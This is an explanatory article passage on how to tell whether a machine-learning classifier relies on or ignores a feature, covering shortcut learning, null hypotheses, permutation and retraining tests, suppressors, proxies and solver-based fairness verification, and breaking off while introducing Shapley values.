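# How to tell whether a classifier relies on a feature or ignores it

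## What it means for a classifier to ignore a feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "disease" and "no disease", or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers today are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs match the correct answers on a large set of examples. The correct answer for an example is its label. A feature is one input variable, such as a patient's age, or one describable property of the input, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray.

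A classifier need not depend on every feature it receives, and its accuracy does not show which ones it depends on. This matters because a feature can predict the label well in the training data but not elsewhere, and a classifier that depends on that feature will fail there without warning.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose that a hospital trains classifiers to detect a lung disease from X-rays, and that half of the X-rays come from patients who have it. Each image has or lacks a lesion sign, L, which is a shadow that a radiologist would look for. L matches the label on 90% of images at every hospital. Each image also has or lacks a hospital tag, T, which one of the scanners prints in the corner. Staff at the training hospital send most suspected cases to that scanner, so T matches the label on 90% of images there. At other hospitals, T matches the label on 50% of images, which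 is no better than chance. L and T are independent given the label. Among patients with the disease, for example, the tag is equally common on images with and without the lesion sign.

Model A outputs "disease" whenever the lesion sign is present, and Model B does so whenever the tag is present. At the training hospital, both are right 90% of the time. At a new hospital, A is still right 90% of the time, but B falls to 50%.

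Testing on more images from the training hospital would not show which of A and B is more accurate. They give the same answer on 82% of those images, and each is right on half of the other 18%. A rule that combines both features does no better. It is right 98.8% of the time when L and T agree, but when they disagree the evidence cancels exactly and the rule is right only half the time, so its overall accuracy is also 90%.

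L is a core feature, meaning its link to the label holds wherever the model will be used. T has a spurious correlation with the label, which holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Model B is a case of shortcut learning because it has learned to predict from a spuriously correlated feature instead of the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) formalizes these ideas by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. The tag fits this definition of a spurious part. At the training hospital, an X-ray with the lesion sign has a 90% chance of coming from a sick patient; the chance rises to 98.8% if the tag is also present and drops to 50% if it is missing. At a new hospital,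 the chance is 90% with or without the tag.

Other definitions exist. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut, and it describes two approaches. One is based on generalisation and counts any feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data shift. The other is based on causes and counts a feature if its correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable. Applying the causal definition requires knowledge of how the data were generated, while the generalisation definition requires only data from another source, which is often easier to get.

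*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which are properties of a model. It also sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The hospital tag is an example of the second kind. The survey adds that a feature's relevance depends on the task, since water would be the right feature for a program meant to recognise habitats.

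Trained neural networks behave at least partly like model B. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image (0.5 is chance). The networks scored 0.92 on test images with the same link between watermark and species, and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both. Networks whose training images had the watermark on half of each species scored 0.89 on both test sets. The first group therefore relied on the watermark, but also on other features, since it still scored well above chance when the watermark was equally common on both species.

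### Ignoring a feature and being unable to use it

Suppose model A is a small neural network with one hidden layer, an internal stage between input and output. The hidden layer holds one number for L and one for T. The output is a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on T's number is zero. Another model, C, predicts L from X-rays after a preprocessing step paints over the corner of each one.

A and C give the same output on every image, whether the tag is present, absent or pasted in from another scan, so no test that only feeds in images and reads the outputs can tell them apart. But A ignores the tag, while C is unable to use it. A classifier relies on a feature if changing the feature while everything else stays fixed changes the output for at least some inputs. It ignores a feature if it receives the feature and could be made to use it, but does not rely on it. It is unable to use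 a feature if it does not rely on it because the information never arrives, gets lost inside the model, or enters in a way that this type of model cannot express.

This distinction is central, and it affects what happens when somebody changes the model. Raising A's one zero weight makes A rely on the tag. Further training at the training hospital could easily raise that weight, because the tag still provides information about the label that the lesion sign doesn't. No change to C's weights would make C rely on the tag; an engineer would have to remove the preprocessing step.

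Networks like model A are easy to find. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every weight setting with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible training error. The first layer may carry task-irrelevant directions of the input into the hidden layer, as long as the second layer cancels any interference with the output. This leaves so much freedom that they could choose a solution whose hidden-layer values trace the outline of an elephant, without changing the outputs. If the weights must also be as small as possible overall, the irrelevant directions drop out of the hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that models that agree on a task can still differ in which irrelevant information they discard. Neither result explains how training would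 produce model A in particular, since the tag helps with the task at the training hospital.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) uses almost the same construction as model A in a proof. The internal state has two independent parts, M and Z, and the output is the sign of Z. An observer can read M exactly from the state, but changing M never changes the output. Finding a feature inside a model therefore does not show that the model relies on it, though measurements of the internal state can at least distinguish A from C.

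A classifier can be unable to use a feature in several ways. The simplest is a missing input, as in C, and it is also the one people most often overestimate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to "fairness through unawareness", the practice of deleting a protected attribute such as gender from the data, because other variables still encode the attribute indirectly. Similarly, painting over the tag in the X-rays makes a model unable to use the tag, but the scanner may also leave a characteristic contrast or border that the model could use instead.

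A model can also lose information it has received. Su and Zhang give the example of a quantity M, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in a model whose internal state keeps only M². The state still carries the size of M but not its sign, because +2 and −2 both become 4. No readout of the state can therefore predict M better than a constant guess of zero, which has an average squared error of 1. Nothing computed from that state alone can depend on the sign, whatever the weights.

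Finally, a model may ignore a feature because its type of model can't represent how the feature relates to the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a feature X₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and an outcome equal to X₁². Although X₁ completely determines the outcome, it doesn't improve the predictions of a linear model that receives only X₁, because the outcome rises equally on both sides of zero and the best straight line is flat. The fitted model does not rely on X₁, but it would be wrong to conclude that X₁ is uninformative or that a more flexible model would also ignore it.

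Tanaka and colleagues compared removing information from a model's input with only discouraging the model from using it. Their models predict how well optimisation algorithms will do on a given problem. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't change how the algorithms behave. But it made the predictions worse. A model with the usual features explained 85% of the variance in performance on the original problems and 23% on stretched ones. When the values were replaced by their ranks, which stretching doesn't affect, the model explained 66% on both. Keeping the values and adding stretched problems to the training data raised the figure on stretched problems to at least 53%, but doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the stretching completely.

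### The functional null

Raskutti and colleagues use the term "null importance" for a precise statement of what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. The version that matches "no reliance" is the functional null. Write an input as (t, r), where t is the feature in question and r is everything else, and write f for the model's function from inputs to outputs. The functional null then has a global, a local and a pointwise form:

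- Global: there is a function g such that f(t, r) = g(r) for every t and every r. Equivalently, the largest difference in output between any two inputs that differ only in t is zero.
- Local, at a given input: the same equation holds for all inputs in some neighbourhood of that input.
- Pointwise, at a given input: the slope of f with respect to t, ∂f/∂t, is zero there.

A classifier relies on t if it fails to ignore t in the global form. One pair of inputs that differ only in t and get different outputs proves reliance, but ruling it out requires showing that every such pair gets the same output. This is easy for the simplified model A because there are only two pairs to compare, tag on and tag off with the lesion sign and tag on and tag off without it. Real X-rays with a million pixels have too many possible pairs to check each one.

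For smooth functions, the global form implies the local one, and the local form implies the pointwise one. Neither implication holds in reverse. The function t² has zero slope at t = 0 but changes on either side of it. A model that outputs "disease" whenever a blood reading exceeds 50 depends only on that reading, yet it is locally null at a reading of 70, and at every other reading except 50, because small enough changes there don't affect the output. A zero slope is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. Attribution scores (numbers that an explanation method assigns to features as their shares in a prediction) have the same weakness when they are computed from slopes.

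Su and Zhang define use slightly differently. For them, a classifier uses M if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. This usually agrees with the functional definition, but it can miss reliance whose effects cancel out across a population. Suppose a model outputs "disease" when exactly one of L and T is present. Switching the tag on or off flips the output for every patient, but because half of the patients have the lesion sign, 50% of the outputs are "disease" either way. The functional definition counts this as complete reliance, which is surely correct for each individual patient.

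### Other meanings of irrelevance

People often disagree about whether a feature "matters" because they use different null hypotheses. Besides the functional null, Raskutti and colleagues define statistical, risk-based and causal ones, and whether the tag at the training hospital matters depends on which null is used. The label there has one bit of uncertainty, which gives a scale for the first two rows.

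| Null | The feature is irrelevant if | The tag at the training hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the label | Relevant: it carries 0.53 bits about the label |
| Conditional statistical | it is independent of the label given the other features | Relevant: it adds 0.21 bits to what L carries |
| Risk-based | the best model without it does as well as the best model with it | Irrelevant if only errors count; relevant if the score rewards accurate probabilities |
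| Causal | setting it by hand would not change the label | Irrelevant: printing a tag makes nobody ill |
| Global functional | the model's output never changes with it | Irrelevant for A and C; relevant for B |

Only the last row depends on which trained model is used. The statistical and causal nulls describe the world, and the risk-based null describes the best that a whole family of models can do, so a hospital could establish all four for the tag and still not know whether it had bought model A or model B.

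Raskutti and colleagues prove that the conditional and functional nulls coincide under certain conditions, chiefly that the features determine the outcome exactly and that no feature duplicates information in the others. In their counterexample with duplicated features, X₁ is normally distributed, X₂ is an exact copy of it, and the output is their average. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds no information about the output, so X₁ is conditionally null, and by symmetry so is X₂. But the function gives 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for the input (2, 0), which differ only in X₁, so the model relies on X₁, and equally on X₂.

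The input (2, 0) never occurs while the copies match, so reliance that only such inputs reveal can be harmless, but only as long as the copies keep matching. If a tag appears both on the image and in the file header, and a new hospital fills in only one of them, mismatched inputs become ordinary. A model that outputs X₂ alone would give identical answers on all the original data and different answers at that hospital, so agreement on every image collected so far does not settle what two models rely on.

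### Features with no link to the label

A feature's link to the label and a model's use of the feature can come apart in both directions.

| | The model uses the feature | The model does not use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the label | Model B and the tag at the training hospital | Model A and the tag at the training hospital |
| Not linked to the label | A suppressor | Model A and a random serial number on the film |

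Finding a spurious correlation in a dataset does not show that a model trained on it relies on that correlation, because the model may fall in the upper right cell. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, treats finding the correlation and testing whether the model relies on it as separate steps, because a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate spuriously with the label.

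The lower left cell describes a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that a good model still uses to cancel noise in another feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let s be normally distributed noise with variance 1, independent of y. The model receives x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y, while the sign of x₁ gives the right label 84% of the time. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so the best predictor is always right and puts as much weight on x₂ as on x₁. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to warn against reading the weights as importance. A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the feature it corrects. In the general linear version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the weight on x₂ grows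 as the shared noise gets weaker in x₂, because the model has to amplify it to cancel the noise in x₁.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. They argue that such cases cast doubt on the notion of "using a feature". In an example equivalent to x₁ − x₂, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor x₂, the feature used for correction, and they point out that intervening on x₂ would not change the output.

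Whether that last claim is true depends on the intervention. If the noise s changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. If x₂ changes while x₁ stays fixed, the output changes by the full amount. Reliance, as defined above, concerns the second kind of change, so the model relies on x₂. This matters in practice because if the sensor that supplies x₂ breaks and reports zero, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. Haufe and colleagues are right, however, that reliance alone does not show how the model uses a feature. A model that relies on a protected attribute such as gender may be predicting from it, or may be removing its influence from another measurement.

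A steady test score also doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a feature, because the feature may be a suppressor. Clark and colleagues trained their second group of networks with the watermark equally common on cats and dogs, and these networks did equally well whether or not the watermark was linked to species in the test images. They had not learned the watermark as a shortcut to species, but they may still have used it, since a network that detects the watermark can subtract it from the part of the animal it covers.

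## Tests that change the feature, and proofs that no change matters

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a feature is to change the feature, keep the rest of the input fixed, and see whether the output changes. For the hospital tag, the test has four steps:

1. Collect X-rays, some with the tag and some without.
2. Run the classifier on each one and record the output.
3. Copy each image and change only the tag, painting over it where it is present and pasting one in where it is absent.
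4. Run the classifier on the copies and count how many outputs differ from the originals.

This changes 0% of model A's outputs and 100% of model B's, although both models are right 90% of the time at the training hospital. The test needs no labels, because it compares a model only with itself. It does not show why an output stays the same. For example, model C also gets 0%, because its preprocessing step paints over the corner.

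The result depends on which output the tester records. Many classifiers compute a probability and then compare it with a threshold. If the tag raises the probability of disease by 5 percentage points, flipping the tag changes the probability on every image, but it changes the category only on the few images close to the threshold. Recording probabilities makes such weak reliance much easier to find.

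A tester also has to think of a feature before testing it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that testers can reveal an artifact's effect by comparing pairs of images with and without it if they know about it in advance, but that nobody can realistically anticipate every artifact in a dataset.

### Permutation importance and model reliance

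A tester can add or remove a tag, but a blood pressure reading has no obvious opposite. Permutation importance therefore takes replacement values from the data. The tester shuffles one feature across the dataset, so that each patient gets the blood pressure of a randomly chosen patient but keeps all their other values. The tester then measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Shuffling preserves how common each value is but breaks the feature's link to the label.

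Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a ratio of this kind, which they call model reliance:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature switched) / (expected loss on the original data)

The loss is a penalty for bad predictions, which in the X-ray example can be the error rate. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature does not affect the loss, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles it. Model A misclassifies 10% of images whether or not the tags are scrambled, so its ratio is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Scrambling makes the tag useless to model B, whose error rate rises from 10% to 50%, so its ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5.

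Fisher and colleagues estimate the ratio's numerator by combining each record's feature value with the rest of every other record. A thousand X-rays give 999,000 combinations. If that is too many, the tester can split the data in half and swap the feature's values between the halves. Both methods give unbiased estimates. Fisher and colleagues mainly study how widely the ratio varies among models that predict about equally well, but each ratio describes a single model.

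Model reliance measures a feature's effect on the loss, which is not the same as its effect on the output. The difference shows up when model B moves to another hospital:

| Model and test data | Error rate | Error rate with tags switched | Model reliance | Outputs changed by flipping the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, training hospital | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0% |
| B, training hospital | 10% | 50% | 5 | 100% |
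| B, new hospital, where the tag matches the label half the time | 50% | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| B, a hospital where the tag matches the label 10% of the time | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 100% |

Model B is the same program in the last three rows and depends entirely on the tag in each. At the new hospital, the tag is useless, so scrambling it does no further harm. In the last row, scrambling the tag helps because the tag mostly points to the wrong answer. A ratio of 1 therefore shows that the model gains nothing from the feature on these data. The tester should also count changed outputs to find out whether the model ignores the feature.

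### Leaving the feature out and retraining

Another common test removes the feature from the training data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of the old one. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. In the X-ray example, the best accuracy is 90% with both L and T, and also 90% with either one alone. Dropping T therefore does not lower the best accuracy, although model B depends on T completely. Dropping both features reduces accuracy to chance.

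The test fails here because it compares two models. Fisher and colleagues point out that the result does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because the two models share only the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of attribution scores. If a model uses only one feature and a retrained model does equally well with another, the comparison wrongly suggests that the first feature did not matter to the original.

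Retraining can also make a feature look important to a model that ignores it. If the hospital scores models on the accuracy of their probabilities, the best model with L and T beats the best model with L alone, because T adds 0.21 bits of information. Retraining without T would then worsen the score, even if the hospital is using model A, which ignores T.

Raskutti and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which features came in nearly identical pairs and the outcome depended on the average of each pair. LOCO gave the paired features so little importance that they were hard to distinguish from noise variables, because when one feature was removed, the other supplied nearly the same information. Permutation importance, applied to the true function, identified both features in each pair as important.

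Retraining instead tests whether the feature is redundant, which is also useful to know. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, distinguish redundancy from contribution with a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃ and X₃ influences the outcome. X₁ helps to predict the outcome on its own but adds nothing once X₂ or X₃ is available. They also note that LOCO becomes less dependable when features depend strongly on each other. For a hospital that finds it has model B, redundancy is good news because a model without the tag can be just as accurate.

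### What a sample of tests can establish

A single changed output proves that the classifier relies on the feature, but if no outputs change, the test only limits how often the classifier could rely on it. Suppose changing the feature would alter the output on a fraction p of all inputs. If a tester draws n inputs independently at random, the chance that no output changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a change, the tester can say with 95% confidence that changing the feature would alter the output on at most about 0.3% of inputs.

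This is often good enough for estimating average performance, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. If the tag matters on 1 image in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 trials will include no such image. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 30,000 trials.

The bound also applies only to the population the tester sampled. Suppose a model uses the tag only for patients with a pacemaker, who make up 1 in 10,000 patients at the training hospital. At a heart clinic where 1 in 5 patients has a pacemaker, the model would use the tag on 20% of images. Testing more random patients from the training hospital would never put a useful limit on that rate.

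Testers are more likely to find reliance on a feature if they search for it instead of only sampling at random. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes tools that do this for legally protected attributes such as race, sex and age. One of them, Aequitas, first samples the whole input space and then makes small changes to promising inputs to find more cases where the attribute alters the decision. If such a search finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the trials are not independent random draws.

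### Unrealistic inputs, redundant features and proxies

Permuting correlated features can create inputs that never occur. For example, shuffling the number of pregnancies across a hospital's records would produce records such as a four-year-old with three pregnancies. The model was not trained on such records, so its output on them may be arbitrary, and a high permutation importance may reflect behaviour that no real patient would trigger.

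The usual remedy is to swap values only between similar records. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of model reliance, which measures how much a model relies on information that one feature carries and the others don't. For model B, this means swapping tags only between images with the same lesion status. Since 82% of images with the lesion sign have the tag and 82% of images without the sign don't, many swaps leave the tag unchanged. The error rate rises to 24.4% instead of 50%, and the ratio is 2.44 instead of 5.

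Restricting the swaps this way can hide a model's reliance on a feature. If two features are exact copies, swapping one between records that have the same value for the other never changes anything. The conditional ratio is then 1 even for a model that uses only that feature. The conditional test is the right one for predicting how the model will behave while the features keep their present relationship, but the unrestricted test is better for finding out what could happen if that relationship changes.

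Edited images have a related problem, because the model may react to the edit itself. If an output changes when someone paints a grey box over the tag, the cause could be the missing tag or the new box. If painting the same box over an empty part of other images changes the outputs equally often, the test has not shown that the model relies on the tag.

Removing a feature may not change the output even when the model relies on it, because a redundant feature can produce the same output. Suppose a scanner prints a tag in two corners and a model outputs "disease" if either tag is present. On an image with both tags, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues use such an OR of two active inputs to criticise evaluations that remove features one at a time, since the first feature removed always appears useless. In this case, it is enough to test adding a tag as well,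 because adding one to an image with neither changes the output from "no disease" to "disease".

Some features change a prediction only when they are changed together. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a classifier with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. On the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Changing x₁ alone makes the output x₃, which is also 1, and changing x₃ alone has no effect because the output is still x₂. Changing both gives 0. In the paper, a contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction while the rest stay fixed, and that contains no smaller set that can do so. This input has two, x₂ alone and x₁ with x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1) they are x₁ alone and x₂ alone, so x₃ is irrelevant to this prediction, although it was relevant to the first.

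Testing every group of features is impractical, since 20 features form more than a million groups. But changing one feature at a time is enough if the tests cover every possible input. Changing x₁ and x₃ together gives the same result as changing x₁ first and then x₃, so if the output differs at the end, it must have changed at one of the two steps. Here it changes at the second step, when x₃ goes from 1 to 0 while x₁ is already 0. Single-feature tests therefore miss redundant features only when the test set leaves out these intermediate inputs. A tester who excludes unrealistic inputs may leave them out, and should therefore change correlated features as a group.

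Proxies are features that carry the same information as the feature under test, such as the scanner's contrast or border. A model that uses a proxy can pass every flip test for the printed tag. To check for proxies, the hospital can paint over the tags and train a second classifier to predict from the rest of the image whether a tag was there. If the second classifier does better than chance, a proxy exists.

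Raskutti and colleagues discuss a stricter definition from the fairness literature, in which a feature is a proxy if it contains information about the protected attribute that the other features do not. Two identical proxies would both fail to meet this definition, because neither adds information to the other.

Finding a proxy does not show that the model uses it. The best test would be to X-ray the same patients on both scanners. This would change the tag, contrast and border together while keeping each patient's anatomy nearly constant. When no such experiment is possible, analysts need stronger assumptions. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting their own models to its scores. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one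 of their well-fitting models relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

Developers can also train models to conceal their reliance on a feature from explanation methods.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A proof of independence has to cover every input, including the ones that nobody would think to test. The usual approach is to search for a counterexample by asking a question about the model's function f, where t and t′ are values of the feature and r is the rest of the input:

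Do t, t′ and r exist, within their allowed ranges, such that f(t, r) ≠ f(t′, r)?

A solver is a program that answers such questions by logical and numerical reasoning. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that "satisfiable" means the solver has found a counterexample, which it returns, and "unsatisfiable" means none exists, which proves the property. If the solver runs out of time, the result is "unknown".

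The question compares two runs of the same model, so the tester gives the solver two copies of the network, which receive the same r but may differ in the value of the feature. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) equates ignoring a feature with non-interference, a long-established requirement in computer security that a program's output not depend on the secret part of its input. Any tool that can decide whether two networks compute the same function can therefore also decide whether one network ignores a feature.

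No known method can answer the question quickly for every model. To see why, let φ(x) be a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) AND so on, and define a classifier with one extra input b:

f(x, b) = φ(x) AND b

If no values of x make φ true, f always outputs 0 and ignores b. If some x makes φ true, then f(x, 0) = 0 and f(x, 1) = 1, so f depends on b. Deciding whether f depends on b is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether φ can be true, which is the satisfiability problem. That problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. A small neural network can represent such a formula, so the question is no easier for neural networks in general.

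The example also shows that sampling can fail badly. If φ has 50 variables and only one combination of values makes it true, a random input has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of revealing that b matters.

Most trained networks are not built to be this difficult. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard in general, but that recent tools have become much faster and can handle much larger networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says verification becomes difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons. But both papers discuss verification in general, and most verification work concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input do not change the category the network assigns it.

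Proving that a classifier ignores a feature is harder than proving robustness, because the claim covers all inputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) makes this point about protected attributes and concludes that methods for checking robustness around a single input are not enough. Widening the region to include all inputs doesn't work either, because a robustness tool would then have to prove that every input gets the same category, which is false for any useful classifier.

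### How verifiers narrow the search

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can handle easily. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reduces the number of patterns by dividing the input space into parts. Within a small part, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, many neurons can never activate. Fairify removes those neurons and passes the smaller network to the solver. If the solver finds a counterexample in any part, the network relies on the attribute, but the solver has to rule out counterexamples in every part to prove that it doesn't.

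Other tools avoid most of the solver's work by computing bounds. They start with the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a small hiring network that receives an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. These inputs give 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The network recommends hiring when its output is above 0.

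Over all applicants at once, the bounds are too wide to show whether gender can change a decision. FairQuant then computes separate bounds for applicants with interview scores of 4 and 5. Their outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Both ranges are entirely above 0, so gender cannot change the decision for any of these 12 pairs. A further split proves the same for the 6 pairs with a score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include a counterexample in which both applicants have a score of 1 and three years of experience, and the network recommends the woman but rejects the man.

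Splitting is necessary because the bounds are often much wider than the true range. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a protected attribute x₁ between 0 and 8 and another input x₂ between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons receive x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, and the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Each neuron can reach 14, so the method calculates a minimum output of 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. But one neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and the other only when x₂ is −1. Their sum never exceeds 16, so the true minimum is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

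This kind of error can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. If the output in the example were 0.8 higher, its true minimum would be 0.2, so the classifier would put every input in the positive category and x₁ would never affect the decision. But the calculated minimum would be −1.0, so the tool would have to split the inputs further or return "unknown".

### Results on networks and protected attributes

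Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks, with at most a few hundred neurons each, that predict income, credit risk or whether a bank customer will accept an offer. A standard solver without their improvements settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when they allowed an hour and used smaller parts. It found that all 22 networks rely on the protected attribute.

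Some counterexamples describe unusual people. For one income network, Fairify found two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, differ only in race, and get different predictions. This pair proves that the network relies on race, but not that it treats many real people differently. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that a solver may return combinations of feature values outside the intended data unless the query includes the rules that valid inputs obey.

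Kim and colleagues used FairQuant to test the same 25 networks and seven others trained on criminal records, the largest of which has 10,000 hidden neurons. It found counterexamples in all 32, so none of them ignores the protected attribute. FairQuant also calculates the share of possible inputs for which the attribute makes no difference. On the largest network, it proved in 101 seconds that race makes no difference for 97.6% of inputs and does for the other 2.4%.

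A network's number of neurons does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The criminal-records networks have only six inputs. FairQuant took 8 minutes on an income network with 13 inputs and only 200 hidden neurons, and left 75% of its input space undecided. The percentages count every combination of input values equally, so 97.6% of inputs may represent more or less than 97.6% of real defendants.

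On one of the credit networks, Fairify found no counterexample in 30 minutes, while FairQuant took 1.24 seconds to find nine and to prove that age makes no difference for 99.8% of inputs. Even if age mattered for all of the remaining 0.2%, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss every such input about one time in seven, and far more often if counterexamples were rarer.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested two income networks, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 50. When only the protected attribute could change, their tool certified 89% of the tested inputs for the first network and 87% for the second, in less than 0.8 seconds per input. If the attribute has only a few values, running the network once for each value would give the same information. The tool is more useful when the other features may also vary slightly, because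 the number of combinations is then unlimited. But with the widest variation they tried, the certified share fell to 22% and 27%, and checking the larger network took 99 seconds per input.

These results suggest that ordinary training rarely produces a network that completely ignores a protected attribute it receives. This is unsurprising, since nothing in training forces a weight to be exactly zero, and even a tiny effect can change the category of an input very close to the threshold. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* calls exact non-interference the wrong specification for a trained model and suggests measuring how much information gets through instead. A certified percentage, such as FairQuant's, is one practical way to do that.

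Developers who need exact independence can build it in. The simplest way is to withhold the feature, which makes the proof trivial but leaves any proxies in place. Another is to run the model with every value of the feature and average the outputs. This would leave model A unchanged and turn model B into a constant, which would make B's dependence on the tag obvious. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead uses a training method that certifies that protected attributes don't affect the network's decisions.

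Ma and colleagues repair networks after training. Their method first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the bounds for people who differ only in the protected attribute. It then uses a solver to find changes to the last layer that guarantee these people the same category. The guarantee covers only the people in the repair set and anyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute. Across the whole input space, they report an average fairness improvement of 93%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

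Even a complete proof covers only the mathematical model given to the solver and the ranges the tester declared. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* cautions that such a proof does not automatically extend to every detail of the computer's rounded arithmetic.

X-rays add the problem of describing the feature to the solver. A tag is a pattern of pixels, so the tester could ask whether any change to the pixels in the corner can alter the output. Proving that no such change matters for any possible X-ray would mean letting a million other pixels vary too. It is more realistic to fix one X-ray, prove that nothing printed in its corner could change the diagnosis, and repeat this for a sample of patients. Each proof resembles an ordinary robustness query. The result covers every possible tag but only the sampled patients, and the 3/n bound applies to everyone else.

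For networks too large for exact analysis, Tumlin and colleagues also offer a sampling mode. They used it to check three robustness properties of an object detector in about two minutes each, with 99.9% confidence that the calculated range covers at least 99.9% of inputs from the sampled distribution. Flipping a feature in about 6,900 random tests without ever changing the classifier's decision would give an equally strong guarantee about that feature. Their tool does not yet support attention, which is central to today's language models.

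## What a zero attribution does and does not prove

Many analysts look for reliance with attribution scores instead of flip tests or solvers. Each score is a feature's share in one prediction, such as the diagnosis from one patient's X-ray. A score of zero for the hospital tag does not prove that the model ignores the tag. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that made a similar inference, taking scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

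A zero score on one input does not show that the classifier ignores the feature. That claim is easy to confuse with its converse, that an unused feature gets a zero score, which is a theorem for several popular methods.

### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. In machine learning the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. The analyst first chooses a value function v(S), which is the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v at the moment of its reveal:

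φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

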